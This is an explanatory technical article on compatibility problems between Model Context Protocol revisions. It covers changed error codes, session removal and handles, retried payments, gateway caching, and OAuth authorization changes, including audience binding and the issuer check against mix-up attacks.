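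If Clix's page is right, a client written from it would work with Clix but have problems with other 1.0 agents. It would send the role `user`, which a parser generated from the official file would probably reject. If the request were accepted, the client would wait for "completed" and not recognize `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The version header can't prevent either problem, because both sides declare 1.0.

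### When a missing field has a meaning

The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server answer a tool call with a question for the user. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer included. The `resultType` field lets the client tell such a question from a finished result, but legacy servers don't send it. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires clients to treat a result without the field as "complete", which is correct because a legacy server's results are always finished.

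The same rule could hide a bug in a modern server. If the server sends a question but omits `resultType`, a client that follows the rule will treat the question as a finished result, and nobody will answer it. The TypeScript SDK avoids this by accepting a missing `resultType` only on legacy connections and reporting an error on modern ones. This departs from the wording of the overview, which gives compatibility with earlier servers as the reason for the rule but doesn't limit the rule to them. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* does limit it to results from "earlier-protocol servers", so developers who read only one of the two pages could build clients that behave differently.

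*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal that introduced the `resultType` field, recommended that clients treat an unrecognized value as invalid, and the final text requires them to do so.

A question that reaches a legacy client is more dangerous. On a legacy connection the TypeScript SDK removes `resultType`, and if the result has no `content`, fills in a default, presumably an empty list. If a hand-written server sent a question to such a client by mistake, the model would then probably receive a valid, empty result. (The SDK's own server prevents this by converting the question into the older kind of request.)

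Logging changed in the opposite direction, so that a missing field now turns it off. A legacy client sets the level of detail once, with a `logging/setLevel` request. Under the July revision, a client asks for log messages in each request through a `logLevel` field, and a server must not send any if the field is absent. The TypeScript client doesn't add the field automatically. A developer who moves both sides to the new revision and changes nothing else will stop receiving the server's logs without seeing an error, and could easily assume that nothing has gone wrong.

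### A wider range of values

Until the July 2026 revision, a tool's `structuredContent` had to be a JSON object (a set of named fields). Now it can be any JSON value, including a list, a number or null. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for PHP, this applies only from the July revision onward, so a server that checks the revision of each request won't send a bare list to an older client.

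The problem is more likely to arise in the program behind the client. Suppose `run_query` used to return its rows inside an object, as `{"rows": [...]}`, and now returns the list by itself. A program in a language with strict types would probably reject the list. A JavaScript program that reads `structuredContent.rows` would get `undefined`, because a list has no `rows` field. Depending on the next line of code, the program might crash or report that the query found no sales.

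The common JavaScript check `if (result.structuredContent)` also stops being a safe way to test whether the field exists. Every object passes, even an empty one, so the check worked as long as the field could only hold objects. But zero, false and null all fail it. If a tool that counts unpaid invoices returned 0, the program would treat the structured result as missing. Any other count would work, so a developer could easily miss the fault in testing.

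The July revision also lets the schemas for a tool's input and output use every keyword in the 2020 edition of JSON Schema. Validators often ignore keywords they don't support, so an older one might approve arguments that the tool's author meant to forbid. In a related case, where a schema refers to an outside document that the validator can't load, MCP's maintainers recommend rejecting the schema so that the validator doesn't approve arguments without checking every rule.

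### "Resource not found" becomes "invalid parameters"

An MCP server can offer resources, such as documents, which a client reads by address. The November 2025 revision recommended error code -32002 for a resource that doesn't exist. The July revision requires -32602, which already meant "invalid parameters" in JSON-RPC.

According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, -32002 falls in a range that JSON-RPC leaves to individual implementations, and an address that leads nowhere is a kind of invalid parameter. The SDKs had never agreed on a code in any case:

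| Code for a missing resource | SDKs that used it |
|---|---|
| -32002 | C#, Rust, Java, Go, PHP |
| -32602 | TypeScript |
| -32603 | Kotlin |
| 0 | Python |

According to the proposal, the change will have little practical effect, because a client that works with all of these servers can't depend on one code. That is true of a general chat program, but a company that wrote a client for a single Java server could have relied on -32002 for years. After an upgrade, that client would still report an error, but would no longer recognize that it meant a missing document. If the client was supposed to remove deleted documents from a list, it would leave them there.

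For newer clients, -32602 now covers too many cases. Under the July revision, a server must also return it when a request lacks a required field, such as the client's capabilities. If a client treats -32602 as proof that a document is gone and deletes its local copy, a bug in the client's own requests could make it delete copies of documents that still exist. Including the missing resource's address in the error would let a client tell the cases apart, but this is only recommended.

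While both codes are in use, clients should accept either as "not found". The PHP server chooses between them according to the revision of each request. The maintainers also ruled out returning an empty list for a missing resource, because a client couldn't tell it from an existing resource with no content.

### Error codes that changed after the lock

Before a final revision, MCP's maintainers publish a release candidate, a nearly finished text for developers to test. The Model Context Protocol announcement for the July revision gives 21 May 2026 as the date they locked the candidate, which left SDK and client developers about ten weeks to try it out. Three error codes changed during that time:

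| Error | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| `HeaderMismatch` | -32001 | -32020 |
| `MissingRequiredClientCapability` | -32003 | -32021 |
| `UnsupportedProtocolVersion` | -32004 | -32022 |

The Model Context Protocol draft of 29 May, eight days after the lock, still uses the code -32004. *MCP Protocol News* (2026), an unofficial digest, lists the renumbering among the changes for the week of 20 June. The draft of 14 July uses -32022. So the maintainers changed the codes about a month after the lock.

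They had good reason, since older software already used numbers in that range for other purposes. In one Rust library, for example, -32004 meant that a client wasn't subscribed to a resource. The final text leaves -32000 to -32019 to existing implementations and reserves -32020 to -32099 for the specification. Receivers must not assume that any code in the first range has a particular meaning, except -32002. The maintainers also promise not to reuse retired codes.

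A client built on the May draft could mistake a modern server for a legacy one because of the new version error. Suppose the client names an unsupported revision over HTTP, and the server returns status 400 with code -32022. The client is looking for -32004, so it doesn't recognize the error. Under the May rules, a client that gets a 400 without a modern error it recognizes should assume that the server is legacy and send `initialize`. The connection will then fail or, with a dual-era server, continue under the 2025 rules, even if the error listed a modern revision that both sides support.

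This is an inference from the two texts, not a reported incident. That last outcome also requires at least two modern revisions, and only one exists so far. But the other two codes could already cause the same downgrade. If a draft client omits a required header, a final server returns -32020, which should prompt the client to correct its request. The client doesn't recognize that code either, so it falls back to `initialize`. A dual-era server then serves it under older rules that don't require the header, so the omission goes unnoticed.

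On stdio, the May draft covers only two errors, "method not found" and the version error under its old number. It doesn't specify what a client should do with -32022. Many clients would probably stop and report it, which is the better result in this case.

The TypeScript migration guide confirms part of this. If code written for an early release of version 2 contains the old numbers, the guide tells developers to replace them, preferably with the SDK's named constants, which change when the SDK does. Programs on version 1 aren't affected, because that version never had these errors.

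Agentpedia (2026) dates another late change, besides the one to the error codes, to 16 July, twelve days before the final release. This change moved the server's name and version from the body of the `server/discover` reply into `_meta` and made the client's name optional. A client built on the earlier text would look for the server's name in the old place and find nothing, which matters little because the name is only for display and debugging. A server built on the earlier text might reject any request without a client name. In both cases the two sides could declare "2026-07-28", since the May draft already used that date, so checking the version can't show which text each side was built on.

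### "inputRequired" and "input_required"

The release candidate announcement contains a sample in which a server asks the user to confirm deleting three files. Its `resultType` is "inputRequired", while the final changelog has "input_required". The difference is probably due to a mistake in the announcement rather than another late change. According to mcpkit's *MRTR Tutorial*, the proposal by Roth and colleagues was merged on 6 May, about two weeks before the lock, and the Model Context Protocol draft of 29 May already has "input_required".

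The rest of the sample doesn't match the specification either. It labels the question with `"type": "elicitation"`, where the specification has `"method": "elicitation/create"` and puts the details under `params`. The sample may be an illustration written by hand. The TypeScript SDK has a function called `inputRequired`, which could explain the spelling.

If a server developer copied the sample, a compliant client would reject the server's questions because they contain an unknown value, and the developer would find the mistake in the first test. But a poorly written client might check only for "input_required" and treat any other value as finished. The user would never see the question, and the model might report that it had deleted the three files while the server was still waiting for permission.

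## What changes when a revision replaces the transport or removes the session?

The same message can have different effects under two revisions. For example, a call to a shop's `checkout` tool with no arguments is valid under both the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions of MCP. Under the November revision, the server could find the customer's basket through the session. The July revision has no sessions, so the server needs another way to identify the basket. The maintainers also changed what a server should do when a connection drops, which matters a lot if the tool charges the customer.

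### From two addresses to one

The first transport for remote servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) used server-sent events (SSE), a web standard in which a server sends a series of messages over one long HTTP response. Under the 2024 transport rules, a server had two addresses. The client opened a stream at the first address, and the server sent the second address over that stream. The client then sent its requests to the second address by HTTP POST and received the responses on the stream. Since a request and its response used different connections, an operator with several machines needed a way to link each request to the client's stream.

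The March 2025 revision replaced this with Streamable HTTP, which uses a single address. The client sends each message by POST, and the server replies with either one JSON object or an SSE stream that belongs to that request. A client could also send a GET request to open a separate stream, on which the server could send messages at any time, until the July 2026 revision removed that stream. To receive notifications of changes to a server's tools, a client now sends a `subscriptions/listen` request and keeps the response open.

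Old and new transports can't communicate directly, so a mismatch usually causes an obvious failure. According to the Model Context Protocol transport page, operators who want to keep supporting 2024 clients should host the two old addresses alongside the new one. A client that supports both transports tries a POST first. If the server rejects it without returning a recognizable modern error, the client sends a GET and waits for the event that contains the second of the old addresses. The maintainers deprecated the old transport in March 2025 but haven't removed it from the specification.

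From March to June 2025, batching let a client send several JSON-RPC requests together in one list. Speakeasy's *MCP release notes*, an unofficial guide, describes the removal of batching as a simplification for implementers. A server without batching code should reject a list, because it expects a single object. However, if the client sends no version header, the server may treat the request as following the March revision, under which the batch is valid, and then fail to read it.

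The July revision also depends on batching being gone. A client cancels a request by closing its response stream, which works because each stream belongs to one request. If a stream could carry the answers to five requests, the server couldn't tell which of them the client wanted to cancel.

### What the session held

A server could start a session by returning an `Mcp-Session-Id` header during the handshake, and the client then repeated the ID in every later request. The Model Context Protocol release candidate announcement describes this as the normal way to call a tool under the November revision. But the Agentic AI Foundation points out that only the handshake was mandatory, and that each server's developer chose whether to use sessions.

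*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, lists five things that depended on them: the agreed revision and features, questions awaiting an answer, application data such as a shopping basket, lists of tools that could change during the session, and subscriptions to updates. Other proposals moved the revision, the questions and the subscriptions elsewhere. Alexander's proposal deals with the application data and the tool lists.

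The specification never defined how long a session should last. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch, and web clients typically opened one per page load. If a shop kept its baskets in sessions, a ChatGPT user could add a pair of shoes and then find an empty basket at checkout. In a desktop program, items from one conversation could end up in another conversation's order. The evidence about ChatGPT and Claude.ai comes from a server developer's bug report and a forum thread, which show that the problem occurred but not how often.

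The Agentic AI Foundation reports the same danger of two conversations sharing state, and quotes Smith of Hugging Face calling sessions "almost a side effect of the transport". A server developer could therefore misjudge a session even when the client and server used the same revision.

### Baskets with handles

The replacement for the session is a handle, an identifier that the server creates and the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a shop's server offers a `create_basket` tool that returns a `basket_id` such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes that ID whenever it calls `add_item` or `checkout`. MCP doesn't define handles, so it treats a `basket_id` like any other string.

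Handles let a model keep more than one object of the same kind. Suppose an agent starts several smaller agents to research products. They should all add to one basket, but each needs its own browser to avoid interfering with the others. A shared session would give them one basket and one browser, while separate sessions would give each its own basket and browser. With handles, the main agent can give every smaller agent the same `basket_id` and let each create its own `browser_id`.

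The model has to copy the basket ID correctly and keep it in context, but a host may leave the ID out when it summarizes a long conversation to save space. Alexander argues that current models copy identifiers reliably, and that a model that loses part of its conversation would also lose track of what was in a session's basket. The second point is less convincing, because with a session the model could lose track of every item and still call `checkout`, and the server would find the basket. Without a session, a model that has lost the ID can't check out unless the server has a tool for listing the user's baskets, which Alexander recommends but doesn't require.

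Handles also appear in chat logs, where other people may see them. If the server has user accounts, it should check on every call that the user is allowed to access the basket. If it has no accounts, anyone with the ID can use the basket, so the proposal recommends a random ID that is hard to guess and expires.

### Tools that still expect a session

Suppose the shop's developer upgrades the server but leaves `add_item` without a `basket_id`. A local server on stdio may still work, because it can keep the basket in memory while the process runs. The developer could test it on a laptop and see nothing wrong.

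Over HTTP, the result depends on how the code handles a missing session ID. Code that requires an ID returns an error. Code that creates a new basket whenever the ID is missing accepts every item but reports an empty basket at checkout. The worst case is code that looks up the basket without checking that the ID exists. In JavaScript, `undefined` is a valid lookup key, so the server could put every customer's items in the same basket, and the first person to check out would pay for all of them. These are inferences about likely code, not reported incidents.

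The Model Context Protocol page directs a modern-only server to ignore the old `Mcp-Session-Id` header, so a developer whose client still sends it gets no sign that it has no effect.

A server may also have used the session to change which tools it offered. For example, a database server could list a `query` tool only after the model called `connect_database`. The July revision forbids this. The server should list `query` from the start and have it require the `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns. If the developer keeps the old design, a client with a stored tool list may never find `query`, and the model may tell the user that it can't search the database.

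To estimate how many servers the removal would affect, Alexander took a random sample of 1,000 repositories of open-source MCP servers and used a language model to classify them:

| Use of the session ID | Share | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| None in the application | 90.0% | None |
| Routing code from the TypeScript SDK | 3.5% | A new SDK transport removes it |
| Created but never read | 2.8% | Delete one setting |
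| Application data stored under the ID | 2.5% | Use handles or the user's account |
| Routing in a proxy or gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| Login data tied to the ID | 0.5% | Use another identifier |

By this count, 3.7 per cent of the repositories need more than routine cleanup. The true figure is probably higher, because a stdio server can depend on process memory without any reference to a session ID in its code. Alexander calls such servers the most common stateful kind, and the survey would count them among the 90 per cent. The survey also gives a hobby project the same weight as a widely used server, and it excludes companies' private code.

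The maintainers removed sessions without a deprecation period. Developers who still need sessions can keep their servers on the November revision, or support both legacy and modern requests at one address. The Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript shows how to send legacy requests to an existing session-based server and modern ones to a new handler.

### A payment whose response is lost

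Suppose a tool called `pay` charges a customer 100 dollars. The client sends request 7, the server contacts the bank, and the bank takes the money. The client's connection then drops before the response arrives.

Under the November revision, the server should not treat the lost connection as a cancellation. It may also number the events it sends so that the client can resume. If it does, the client reconnects with a GET request and a `Last-Event-ID` header naming the last event it received. The server then sends what the client missed, including the response to request 7, and the customer pays once. But resumption is optional, so with many legacy servers the client can't recover the response either.

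Under the July revision, the client can't resume the stream. The server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but the bank already has the money. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must send the request again under a new ID. It sends the same payment as request 8, and the server treats this as a new order. Both programs have followed the protocol, but the customer pays 200 dollars.

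Keeping the old request ID wouldn't have let a server recognize a repeated payment. The TypeScript and Python SDKs number requests by counting up separately for each client, so two customers could both send a request numbered 7.

The changelog's wording could make duplicate requests more common. It says clients "MUST re-issue" a lost request, which a developer could read as an order to repeat every request automatically, including payments. The maintainers may have meant only that a client that still wants the result has to start again. An SDK built on the first reading might charge the customer twice without asking. Under the second reading, the client could report that it doesn't know whether the payment succeeded and let the user check.

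The usual protection is to make the tool idempotent, so that repeating an operation has no further effect. According to the US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), MCP leaves idempotence to JSON-RPC and the message queue rather than enforcing it directly, and developers may overlook it. But JSON-RPC requires only that the receiver return the request's ID, so in practice the tool's author has to add the protection.

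One way to avoid a duplicate charge is to give `pay` an extra argument that identifies the purchase, such as `"payment_key": "order-58"`. The server records the key before it contacts the bank and adds the receipt when the payment succeeds. If another call arrives with `order-58`, the server returns the first receipt or reports that the payment is still in progress. The server should also pass the key to the bank, if the bank supports this, in case the server crashes after the charge but before it records the receipt.

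The protection works only if both calls use the same key. An SDK that repeats a request will copy the arguments, but a model that writes a new call after an error might generate a different key. A key created by the server is safer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a checkout in three calls. The first creates a basket and returns its ID, the second adds the address, and the third confirms the order. If the client loses the first response, an unused basket remains on the server. If it loses the last, it can confirm the same basket again, and the server can return the existing order. The developer still has to write the check for an existing order, because the basket ID alone doesn't prevent a second charge.

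### When one side closes the stream

The two eras give a closed response stream opposite meanings:

| | Legacy Streamable HTTP | Modern Streamable HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| The connection drops | The server should not assume cancellation | The server must treat it as cancellation |
| The client wants to cancel | It should send a cancellation message | It closes the stream |
| The client wants a lost response | It resumes the stream if the server allows it | It sends a new request |

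A client that supports both eras has to apply the right column to each connection. Suppose its developer uses the modern cancellation method for every connection. A user of a legacy server presses "stop" during a payment, and the client closes the stream without sending a cancellation message. The server treats this as a network fault and completes the payment, while the client reports the payment as cancelled.

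Since November 2025, a legacy server that has sent an event ID may also close the stream on purpose before the response is ready. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced this, the client will treat the disconnection as a network failure and try to reconnect. A client that instead follows the modern rule will send the payment again while the first one is still running, so the customer could pay twice without any network fault.

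### Questions in the middle of a call

Under the legacy rules, a server that needed to ask the user something sent its own request while the original call was still open. The server's code waited for the reply, which arrived in a separate POST. If an operator ran the server on several machines, the reply had to reach the machine that was waiting, or the machines had to share their records.

The July revision replaces this with multi round-trip requests. The server ends the call by returning its question:

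```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay 100 dollars?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "ok": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["ok"]
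          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-state"
  }
}
```

The client asks the user and then repeats the original call under a new ID, with these fields added to its parameters:

```
"inputResponses": {
  "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "ok": true } }
},
"requestState": "protected-state"
```

The server can store any state it needs in `requestState`, a string that the client must return unchanged, so any of the operator's machines can continue the work. The server may request input from the client only in response to a tool call, a prompt request or a resource request, and only in forms the client has declared it supports.

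Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, warns developers that the handler starts again from the top when the answer arrives. Suppose an old handler charges the card and then asks where to send the receipt. Under the legacy rules, the code paused at the question, so the charge ran once. If the developer only replaces the pause with an early return, the charge runs again on the second call. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, advises developers not to complete a purchase before asking for input, and to prepare it in stages or use a key that prevents duplicates. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* page shows that the Ruby client answers and repeats calls automatically, so a developer who uses it may not notice the second call.

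The client could also change `requestState` to skip a step. In Körbächer's example, the server records that it is at step 1 of deleting three files. A malicious client changes this to step 2 and substitutes a different file to avoid the confirmation. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to protect `requestState` against tampering if it affects permissions or what the tool does. It also recommends tying `requestState` to the user and the original request, and giving it a short lifetime.

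These measures don't stop a client from using the same state twice. If the user confirms the payment and the client loses the response, the client may repeat the call with the same valid answer and state. The server therefore has to record that it has already used that confirmation.

Version skew can occur here even between two machines that run the same server. During an upgrade, one machine may create the state with the old release and another may read it with the new one. If "step 2" meant "payment confirmed" in the old release but means "currency chosen" in the new one, the new release could continue from the wrong place. Körbächer recommends including a version in the state and testing retries during a gradual upgrade.

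### Gateways, proxies and caches

An MCP request may pass through a gateway that controls access or a load balancer that chooses a server, and either can now rely on the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. A tool's author can also choose arguments to copy into headers. For example, a database tool could send its `region` argument as `Mcp-Param-Region`, which a gateway could use to choose a nearby server. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the body remains the source of truth. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers disagree with it.

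This check can also reveal an outdated tool descriptor. If the tool's author adds the `region` header after a client has stored the tool list, the client will omit the header from its call. The server then returns a `HeaderMismatch` error, and the client should fetch the list again and repeat the call.

An intermediary that nobody has upgraded can interfere in several ways. Zuplo, a gateway vendor, points out that if a proxy removes unknown headers, the server will reject every request from a compliant client. A less obvious problem involves tool names, which a client may encode in Base64, a way of writing arbitrary text in plain characters. The server decodes the name before comparing it with the body, but a gateway that blocks `transfer_money` by looking only for those exact letters might let the encoded name through.

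Connection time limits also become more serious. Suppose a proxy closes any connection that has been silent for 60 seconds, and a tool needs 90. A legacy server should keep working, and the client may be able to recover the response. A modern server treats the closed stream as a cancellation, and a retry fails the same way. The transport page suggests that servers send occasional blank comments on long streams to keep them open, but a proxy that holds back streamed data until the response is finished may hold back the comments too.

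Gateways that used the session ID for routing need another way to route requests. Some start a separate local process for each session and forward its messages over stdio. Without the ID, such a gateway might start a new process for every request, which would lose the tool's memory, or send all users' requests to one process and mix their data. Alexander suggests routing by the user's account or by an identifier that the gateway issues.

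Removing sessions makes tool lists easier to cache. Previously, a tool list might differ between sessions, so 20 small agents using the same ten servers could need 200 requests to fetch their lists. Now the main agent can fetch ten lists and share them. Along with `ttlMs`, each list has a `cacheScope` field that specifies whether a shared cache may store the list for other users.

A server may still offer different tools to different users according to their permissions. If it marks such a list "private", a shared gateway must not give one user's copy to another. If an older gateway stored lists by session ID and used only the server's address once the ID disappeared, it might show an administrator's tools to everyone. The server should still refuse to run those tools for other users, but the same mistake with a stored document could reveal its contents. A gateway with its own caching rules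 for MCP is a greater risk than an ordinary web cache, which rarely stores responses to POST requests.

### Tasks as an extension

The Model Context Protocol proposal that removed the handshake directs developers to use tasks for work that must survive a lost connection. Under the July extension, the server can respond to a tool call with a `taskId` while the work continues. The client checks progress with `tasks/get`, sends requested input with `tasks/update` and can request cancellation with `tasks/cancel`. If the client disconnects, it can reconnect later and use the same ID.

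In the experimental version, a client opted in to a task for each request and could wait for the answer with `tasks/result`, a method the extension doesn't have. Now the client declares support for the extension, and the server decides which calls become tasks. A partly updated client might therefore start a payment as a task and then receive "method not found" when it asks for the result. The error is easy to notice, but it comes after the server has started the payment, so treating it as a failed payment could lead the user to pay again.

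The maintainers also removed `tasks/list`, because without sessions a server can't safely determine which tasks to show each client. As a result, a client can't use the protocol to find a task whose ID it never received. If the connection drops after the server starts the payment but before the `taskId` arrives, the client may send the payment again and start a second task. The tool therefore still needs a key such as `order-58` on the original call.

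## What happens when the authorization rules change between revisions?

Before a remote server runs a tool such as `pay`, it usually has to know whose money the caller may spend. MCP handles this with OAuth, which lets the user grant access without revealing a password. Local servers on stdio take their credentials from the machine's settings instead. Every MCP revision since March 2025 has changed the OAuth rules. A mismatch can lock the user out, or it can lead a server to accept a token it should have refused, probably without anyone noticing.

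### The parties to an OAuth login

Suppose a chat program needs to read documents in a company's file store, an MCP server at `https://files.example`. In OAuth terms, the chat program is the client and the file store is the resource server. An authorization server at `https://login.files.example` asks the user to log in and approve the access. OAuth identifies the authorization server by that address, which is called the issuer.

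The client first needs an ID that the authorization server recognizes, and getting one is called registration. The client then opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Once the user approves, the server redirects the browser to the client's address (the redirect URI) with a short-lived authorization code attached. The client exchanges the code for an access token and sends the token with every request to the file store. The token has scopes, such as `files:read`, which limit what the client can do. It may also have an audience, which is the server meant to accept it.

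MCP has always required a further protection called PKCE. For each login, the client generates a secret and sends only a hash of it at the start. It reveals the secret when it exchanges the authorization code for a token, so someone who steals only the code can't use it.

### Who issues the token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page for the March revision gives an example in which the MCP server issues its own tokens, although developers could use a separate authorization server. In June, the maintainers classified MCP servers as resource servers, according to the protocol's changelog. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, wrote that a dedicated authorization server, not the MCP server, now handles logins and issues tokens.

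| Revision | Who issues tokens | How the client finds the issuer | How the client registers | New checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-03-26 | Often the MCP server | Metadata at the MCP server's own domain, or default addresses | Dynamic registration recommended | PKCE |
| 2025-06-18 | An authorization server | A metadata file that the MCP server points to | Dynamic registration recommended | Token must name its intended server |
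| 2025-11-25 | An authorization server | The same file, also at a standard address; OpenID discovery allowed | Client metadata documents recommended | Client must confirm PKCE support |
| 2026-07-28 | An authorization server | As in November | Dynamic registration deprecated | Client checks the issuer; stored credentials belong to one issuer |

### Looking for the login page in the old place

When a client built for the March revision connects to a file store built for the June revision, it looks for the authorization server's metadata at `https://files.example`. If it finds none, it tries the default address, `https://files.example/authorize`. Descope, a login vendor, notes that the June revision removed these defaults. The file store no longer has a login page at the default address, so the user sees a "not found" page. The operator could publish a copy at the old metadata address, but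 a client that checks the issuer's name in the file would reject it.

A June client connecting to a March server needs the server's "protected resource metadata", a file listing the authorization servers that the MCP server trusts, but March servers don't have one. The client can log in only if its developer kept the March method as a fallback.

The November revision of the Model Context Protocol gave servers more freedom, which can lock out older clients. The June revision required a server to put the metadata file's address in a header when it refused a request. The November revision lets the server omit the header and keep the file at a standard address, where a June client might not look. It also lets the authorization server describe itself only through OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, whose discovery method June clients did not have to support.

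PKCE can cause a lockout even when the client and the authorization server both support it. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol requires a client to stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support. If a company's server supports PKCE but doesn't list it, logins that used to work could fail after a client update.

### A token meant for another server

den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* begins its account of the threat with a user who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a convincing page. Suppose the page offers a fake planner and the user installs it. The planner names the real authorization server for the user's file store as its own. The user logs in on a genuine page, and the client sends the resulting token to the planner, whose operator uses it to read the user's files.

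Since June 2025, clients must include a `resource` parameter with the address of the server they want to use. The authorization server should write that address into the token as its audience, and the MCP server must reject a token meant for another server. The fake planner would therefore get a token for `https://travel.example`, and the file store would refuse it.

This protection needs all three parties. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) page notes that the audience binding works only if the authorization server supports it, and clients must send `resource` whether it does or not. The results of a gap would be:

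| What is out of date | The stolen token at the file store | The user's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rejected | Works |
| The file store doesn't check the audience | Accepted | Works |
| The client omits `resource`, or the authorization server ignores it | Rejected, unless all tokens share an audience that the file store accepts | Rejected, unless the same is true |

The situation in the last row puts pressure on operators to weaken their servers. If an operator turns on the audience check and the company's authorization server ignores `resource`, every employee is locked out and complains. The operator can restore access in a minute by turning the check off, but the file store then also accepts stolen tokens, and no complaints alert the operator to that problem.

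Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this kind of audience confusion the most common exploit in production. WorkOS (2026), a login vendor, says the `resource` parameter and the audience check are "still widely omitted". If WorkOS is right, many servers and clients still follow the March rules here, whatever revision they declare. Both claims are practitioners' judgements rather than counts, and Dissanayaka doesn't describe a particular incident.

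### One client and two authorization servers

The July 2026 revision deals with a different attack, in which the token has the correct audience but the client sends the authorization code to the wrong place. Suppose the same chat program connects to the file store and to a travel planner whose authorization server, `https://login.travel.example`, belongs to an attacker. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, describes how such a mix-up attack works. Applied to this example, it goes as follows:

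1. The user asks to connect to the travel planner. The client notes that this login belongs to `https://login.travel.example` and opens the browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to `https://login.files.example`. It keeps the chat program's redirect URI but asks for access to the file store.
3. The user sees the file store's real login page, logs in and approves.
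4. The real authorization server sends the browser back to the chat program with a code.
5. The client's record for this login names the attacker's server, so it sends the code there.
6. The attacker exchanges the code at the real authorization server and gets a token for the user's files.

PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker forwards the hash in step 2 and receives the secret along with the code in step 5. The audience check doesn't help either, because the attacker asked for a token for the file store and got one.

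The attack works because an ordinary OAuth response doesn't identify the server that sent it. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, add a parameter called `iss`, for "issuer". With it, the response in step 4 would look like this (split over several lines for readability):

```
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=x7Kq2
  &state=a91c
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.files.example
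```

Under the July rules, the client must record the issuer before it opens the browser and compare it with `iss` in the response before it sends the code anywhere. Here the recorded issuer is `login.travel.example` and `iss` is `login.files.example`, so the client abandons the login. The attacker's server can't remove `iss`, because it doesn't handle the response. As Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett point out, anyone who could alter the response on its way to the client could take the code from it.

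OAuth has another defence, which is to use a separate redirect URI for each authorization server. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that MCP can't rely on this because its recommended form of registration describes the client in one fixed file, which can't list a redirect URI for every authorization server the client might encounter.

### Who remains exposed

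The July revision requires clients to check `iss` but only recommends that authorization servers send it. Three of the four combinations therefore leave the user exposed:

| | The file store's authorization server sends `iss` | It omits `iss` |
|---|---|---|
| Client checks `iss` | Attack fails | Attack can succeed |
| Client doesn't check `iss` | Attack can succeed | Attack can succeed |

OAuth requires clients to ignore parameters they don't recognize, so an older client discards the `iss` parameter that would have protected it. An updated client has nothing to compare if the real authorization server omits `iss`.

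The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page requires the client to reject a response without `iss` if the authorization server's metadata states that responses will include it. That rule doesn't prevent this attack, because the client checks the metadata of the server it recorded in step 1, which is the attacker's. The attacker can omit that statement, and the client will then proceed.

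According to Lauber, the compromise exists because not every authorization server sends `iss` yet. If clients rejected every response without it, they would lock out everyone who logs in through a server that omits it. The maintainers expect a later revision to require `iss` from authorization servers, and the Model Context Protocol release candidate announcement urges operators to start sending it now.

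The MCP server's revision has no effect on this protection. An operator could move the file store to the July revision and still leave its users exposed, because the company's login product doesn't send `iss`. DeCock reports that IdentityServer, made by DeCock's employer, Duende, has supported `iss` for years and sends it by default. Its users are protected as soon as their client checks the value, even if the file store still runs an old revision. The `MCP-Protocol-Version` header can't be used to tell which case applies, because it describes the exchange between the client and the file store, which doesn't involve the authorization server.

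If the developer of a dual-era client applies the July authorization rules only to modern servers, an attacker could also avoid the check by running the travel planner as a legacy server. The developer should check `iss` on every login. Older authorization servers that don't send it will still work.

Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett cite a formal proof that `iss` prevents mix-up attacks, so the defence is well supported. How often anyone attempts the attack against MCP is much less clear, and neither DeCock nor Lauber reports a case. They and the maintainers argue that MCP makes the attack easier because one client often deals with many authorization servers.

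### When the client loses `iss` itself

The new check can also lock out a user when there is no attack. Many chat programs receive the browser's redirect in their own code and pass the result to the SDK. Lauber warns that if a program passes on the authorization code but not `iss`, an updated SDK will reject the login whenever the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server sends `iss`. SDK developers plan to make `iss` an optional argument so that old programs still compile, so a program's developer may not find the problem until a login fails.

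If the authorization server does not declare that it sends `iss`, the same omission causes no error, because the SDK does not require the parameter and continues without it. A developer who tests only with such a server would believe the check was working, although it would never run.

SDKs were still adding the check shortly before the revision came out. On 9 June, mattzcarey (2026) opened a pull request for the TypeScript SDK, *feat(client,core): RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses (SEP-2468)*. It was a draft because it changed functions that other programs call.

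An exact comparison can fail over a single character. The client must not normalize the two addresses before comparing them, so `https://login.files.example/` and `https://login.files.example` don't match. An authorization server with a trailing slash in only one of the two addresses may have worked for years with clients that never compared them.

### The rejected localhost redirect

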